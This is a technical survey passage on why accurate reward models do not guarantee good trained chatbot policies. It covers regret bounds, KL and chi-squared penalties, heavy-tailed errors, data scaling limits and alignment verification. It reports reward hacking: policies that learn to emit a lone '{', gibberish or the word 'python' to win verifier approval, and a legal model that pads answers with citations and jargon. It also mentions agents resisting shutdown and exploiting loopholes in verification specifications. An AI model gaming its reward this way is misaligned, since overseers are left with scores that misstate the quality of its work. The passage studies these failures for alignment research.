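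If, as this reply holds, the model sets a standard, a 70/30 vote no longer implies a reward gap of 0.85, and neither accuracy nor calibration on votes can show that the model is right. Someone has to write the standard down. Borda count is a possible standard for settling disagreements. Developers who use Bradley–Terry training adopt it, though they may not have chosen it, and the result depends on which answers they happened to compare.

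Parts of a standard can be precise enough for a test to show that a model violates them. One such requirement is "a harmful answer must never score above a safe refusal", provided that someone has defined "harmful". In the tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model trained only on harmlessness votes came closest to meeting this requirement, but it still scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the trick prompts. It also did no better than chance at predicting which answers people found helpful.

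## What a guarantee for a reward model says about the policy trained on it

A chatbot's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to write. When developers use a reward model's scores to choose among the chatbot's answers or to train it, the policy moves towards whatever scores highly. A guarantee such as "95% accuracy on typical pairs of answers" covers only answers like those in the test, and the trained policy may write quite different ones, much as pedestrians may walk differently once a car changes its plan.

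### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer highest but ranks all the others correctly. On random pairs of answers, the reward model is right about 99.8% of the time, because only one pair in 500 includes the bad answer. A test on 500 random answers would miss the bad one 61% of the time.

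In a method called best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It returns the bad answer whenever at least one of the n is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 9.5% for n = 100 and about 63% for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it gradually makes high-scoring answers more common.

### Regret and the average error of a reward model

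Researchers measure the damage by regret, which compares a policy with the best one possible. If J(π) is the average true reward of policy π, then

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues relate regret to the reward model's expected error, the average gap between learned and true rewards over the data distribution. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed bound on the expected error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to meet the bound and still lead to a policy with high regret.

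A single prompt shows why both are true. Let the true rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose every possible answer has probability at least d in the data. Let y* be the best answer and y the one with the highest learned score. Since y scores at least as high as y*, its true reward is lower by at most the sum of the errors on the two answers. These two errors contribute at least d times their sum to the expected error ε. A policy that always outputs y therefore has regret at most ε/d.

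With 1,000 equally common answers, limiting regret to 10% requires an expected error of at most 0.0001. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 pieces each. The rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the required error would be too small to achieve.

An answer with a true reward of 0 and probability p in the data is enough to show the negative result. If the reward model scores this answer just above 1 and is exactly right about everything else, its expected error is barely more than p, but a policy that always picks the highest score has a regret of 1. In the example above, p is 0.001. Good chatbots rarely give very bad answers, so data collected from them tend to have this weakness.

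A large error can also be harmless. If a reward model adds the same constant to every true reward, the ranking of the answers doesn't change (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, the chatbot as it was before this training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the new policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

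The table shows the smallest distance at which a policy can give the bad answer more often than the reference does. The last column instead uses the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself and subtracts 1.

| Share of bad answers | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 nats | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.37 nats | 9.8 |
| 50% | 2.8 nats | 249 |
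| 100% | 6.9 nats | 999 |

A limit on the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy guarantees that behaviour rare in the reference policy stays below a known frequency, and it requires no knowledge of the reward model's errors. With a limit of 0.37 nats, anything the reference policy does once in 1,000 attempts can happen at most 10% of the time in the trained policy. But the limit restricts rare excellent answers in the same way.

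A policy's distance from the reference doesn't determine the risk by itself. Wahi cites a bound that puts best-of-n at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. In our example, best-of-100 returns the bad answer 9.5% of the time, but another policy within 3.6 nats of the reference could return it 62% of the time. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret, even when training penalizes distance from the reference.

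### A guarantee from correlation

A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the reward model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that its scores have a correlation of r with the true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. If we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

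Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. If training raises the learned reward by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If the learned reward rises by only 0.5, the lower limit is −0.125, so the new policy might be slightly worse than the reference. For a policy that always gives the bad answer, χ² is 999, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the learned reward rises by more than 19 standard deviations.

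The proof separates the learned reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² on the reference policy's behaviour. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most that remainder's standard deviation times √χ².

The result limits the new policy's regret only relative to the reference policy's. If the guaranteed gain isn't negative, the new policy is at least as close to the best possible as the reference is, but if the reference is poor, the new policy may be poor too. Using the result also requires knowing r, but nobody observes the true rewards directly, and raters who disagree may not share a single true reward.

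In a chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the true reward and trained policies on a smaller one. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the large model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

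In tasks with many steps, the important difference between a policy and its reference policy is in the situations they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward prioritised saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the reference policy in each decision but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in individual decisions can't guarantee an improvement in general, so they penalise differences in the situations reached instead. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, but the researchers expect them to diverge as chatbots use tools and hold longer conversations.

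### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the probability of enormous errors in the learned reward falls too slowly with their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. Rewards above 10,000 then average 20,000, so a policy that raises their probability from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds about 20 to the average learned reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.01 nats. A policy that gets the same gain from rewards above one million has a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. A policy can therefore achieve any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference, even if its answers are no better.

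The result is reassuring if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. In that case, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided that true reward has no upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. It also fails in our example, where the large error always falls on the bad answer.

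Researchers tested two reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A chatbot that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised its average score by less than 0.03. These models therefore don't seem to have the heavy-tail problem, though a bounded or light-tailed reward model can still have exploitable errors.

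### When training reward and quality separate

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a judge can compare the final answer with a known solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first. If the program rejected an answer, a second language model, the verifier, could still accept it.

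The researchers then trained the verifier to judge more accurately, and it improved on the usual measures. On answers that the rules had not accepted, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 49% to 62%.

The trained verifier was a worse source of rewards than the original. After about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the score from GPT-4o, an independent judge whose verdicts had agreed closely with human judgments, fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to write a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the trained verifier accepted as correct. The best version of the policy from this run scored 55.6% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% using the original verifier and 55.0% using rules alone.

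The original verifier wasn't safe either. In a separate test, it accepted 24% of wrong answers that consisted of empty symbols, though the policy never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. A different type of verifier, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of wrong answers in any of the main categories of attack. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the independent judge's.

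Other training runs support the theorem's conclusion that the average error is a poor guide to how the trained policy will perform. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. A policy can't learn to cause random errors like these. In a different experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", which a policy can learn to write, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

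Quality may also stay flat instead of collapsing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. In the second half of training, this reward averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. The flaw in the reward was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary reward models fail this way.

### How much optimisation the data can support

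Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe distance from the reference policy to the number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference, trained on M comparisons, can improve the average true reward by at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

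where p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. This holds for every way of fitting a reward model to the comparisons.

With 600 comparisons, the policy can't improve by more than 3.8 standard deviations even if p = 1, and moving it further than 7.1 nats from the reference doesn't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons the limit is 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. A safety specification would need a limit on how much the policy could lose, but the formula only limits how much it could gain.

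Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. They took the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward reached at any number of answers. The square root of ln M fitted these peaks closely, though for the smallest model ln M itself fitted about as well. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter model's scores to find each peak, but a developer would need new human judgments to know when to stop.

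*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed learned reward. It gives conditions under which optimising that reward provably ends in catastrophe, defined roughly as doing worse than a safety threshold. The threshold is set no higher than the best result an agent could get without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. Avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and each comparison of two answers provides at most one bit. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives good results.

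### Testing behaviour with a few questions

Errors in the reward model and failures of the policy are only loosely connected, so we could test the policy itself. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare their approach to a driving test. They call a robot ε-aligned with a person if, from every starting state, its expected total reward under that person's reward function is within ε of the best possible. This limits unscaled regret in every state, not just on average.

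Their exact test relies on two assumptions:

- Rewards are weighted sums of features that the person and the robot share, such as time on land and time in water.
- The robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses actions that maximise some reward function of this kind.

For every state, the researchers compare an action that is best for the person with one that isn't, and calculate how the expected features differ. Each comparison gives a linear inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy to favour the better action. A standard optimisation method removes the inequalities that follow from the others. Any rational robot whose weights satisfy the remaining inequalities is exactly aligned.

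Suppose a person assigns −1 to each step on land and −50 to each step in water. One route has seven steps on land, and another has three on land and one in water. The robot should prefer the first, so its weights must satisfy 7w_land > 3w_land + w_water, or 4w_land > w_water. A robot with weights of −1 and −3 fails because it prefers one step in water to four more on land.

The tester can ask for the weights of the robot's reward function, for the rewards of enough states to calculate those weights, or for the robot's preferences between routes. In a small grid with an island, a goal and water, two questions about which route the robot prefers are enough to check any rational robot. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, an exact test is impossible, because a robot that chooses at random might act differently next time. In experiments with randomly generated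 grids, tests based on weights or route preferences made no mistakes, while tests based on actions sometimes passed misaligned robots.

Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulator in which the tester had to learn the person's values from preferences. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the best accuracy was 72% on a set of reward functions designed to be about half aligned and half misaligned. The researchers decided which reward functions were truly aligned by checking whether one trajectory produced by each looked reasonable, a procedure they describe as unjustified.

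The assumption of rationality makes it possible to predict behaviour everywhere from a few answers. Without it, a chatbot could prefer honest answers on every test question and still write gibberish when a verifier rewards gibberish. The policies in the mathematics experiment had no known features and weights to check.

### The 2018 proposal for safety certificates

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training agents on learned reward models and then giving outsiders evidence that they could trust the result. This evidence, called a safety certificate, might be a score on a secret test or a formal proof that a computer can check. The paper suggested verifying both the reward model and the policy against a high-level specification, which would cover such things as whether the agent resists being switched off or causes side effects.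 Verification tools could already handle some networks with over a million parameters, so Leike and colleagues thought it might soon be possible to verify networks of practical size.

Nobody had written that high-level specification. Leike and colleagues suggested that a separate model could learn it from people, but noted that a proof would then be only as useful as the learned specification was accurate. They also warned that a policy trained to be easy to verify could exploit loopholes in the specification, just as it exploits errors in a reward model, and so behave badly despite having a valid proof. To address this, they suggested continually updating the specification with feedback from users.

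*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback makes their scores diverge from quality more slowly, but that each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

Leike and colleagues found theoretical guarantees badly lacking in 2018, but guarantees now exist under stated conditions. Besides the results above, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward falls. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the learned and true reward functions, a measure of how much they differ. If the bound is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

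Formal proof has advanced most where the specification is mathematical, but even there someone has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates each answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, presumably because the translation had changed the meaning. None of these methods has certified that a chatbot trained on a reward model does what its users intend.
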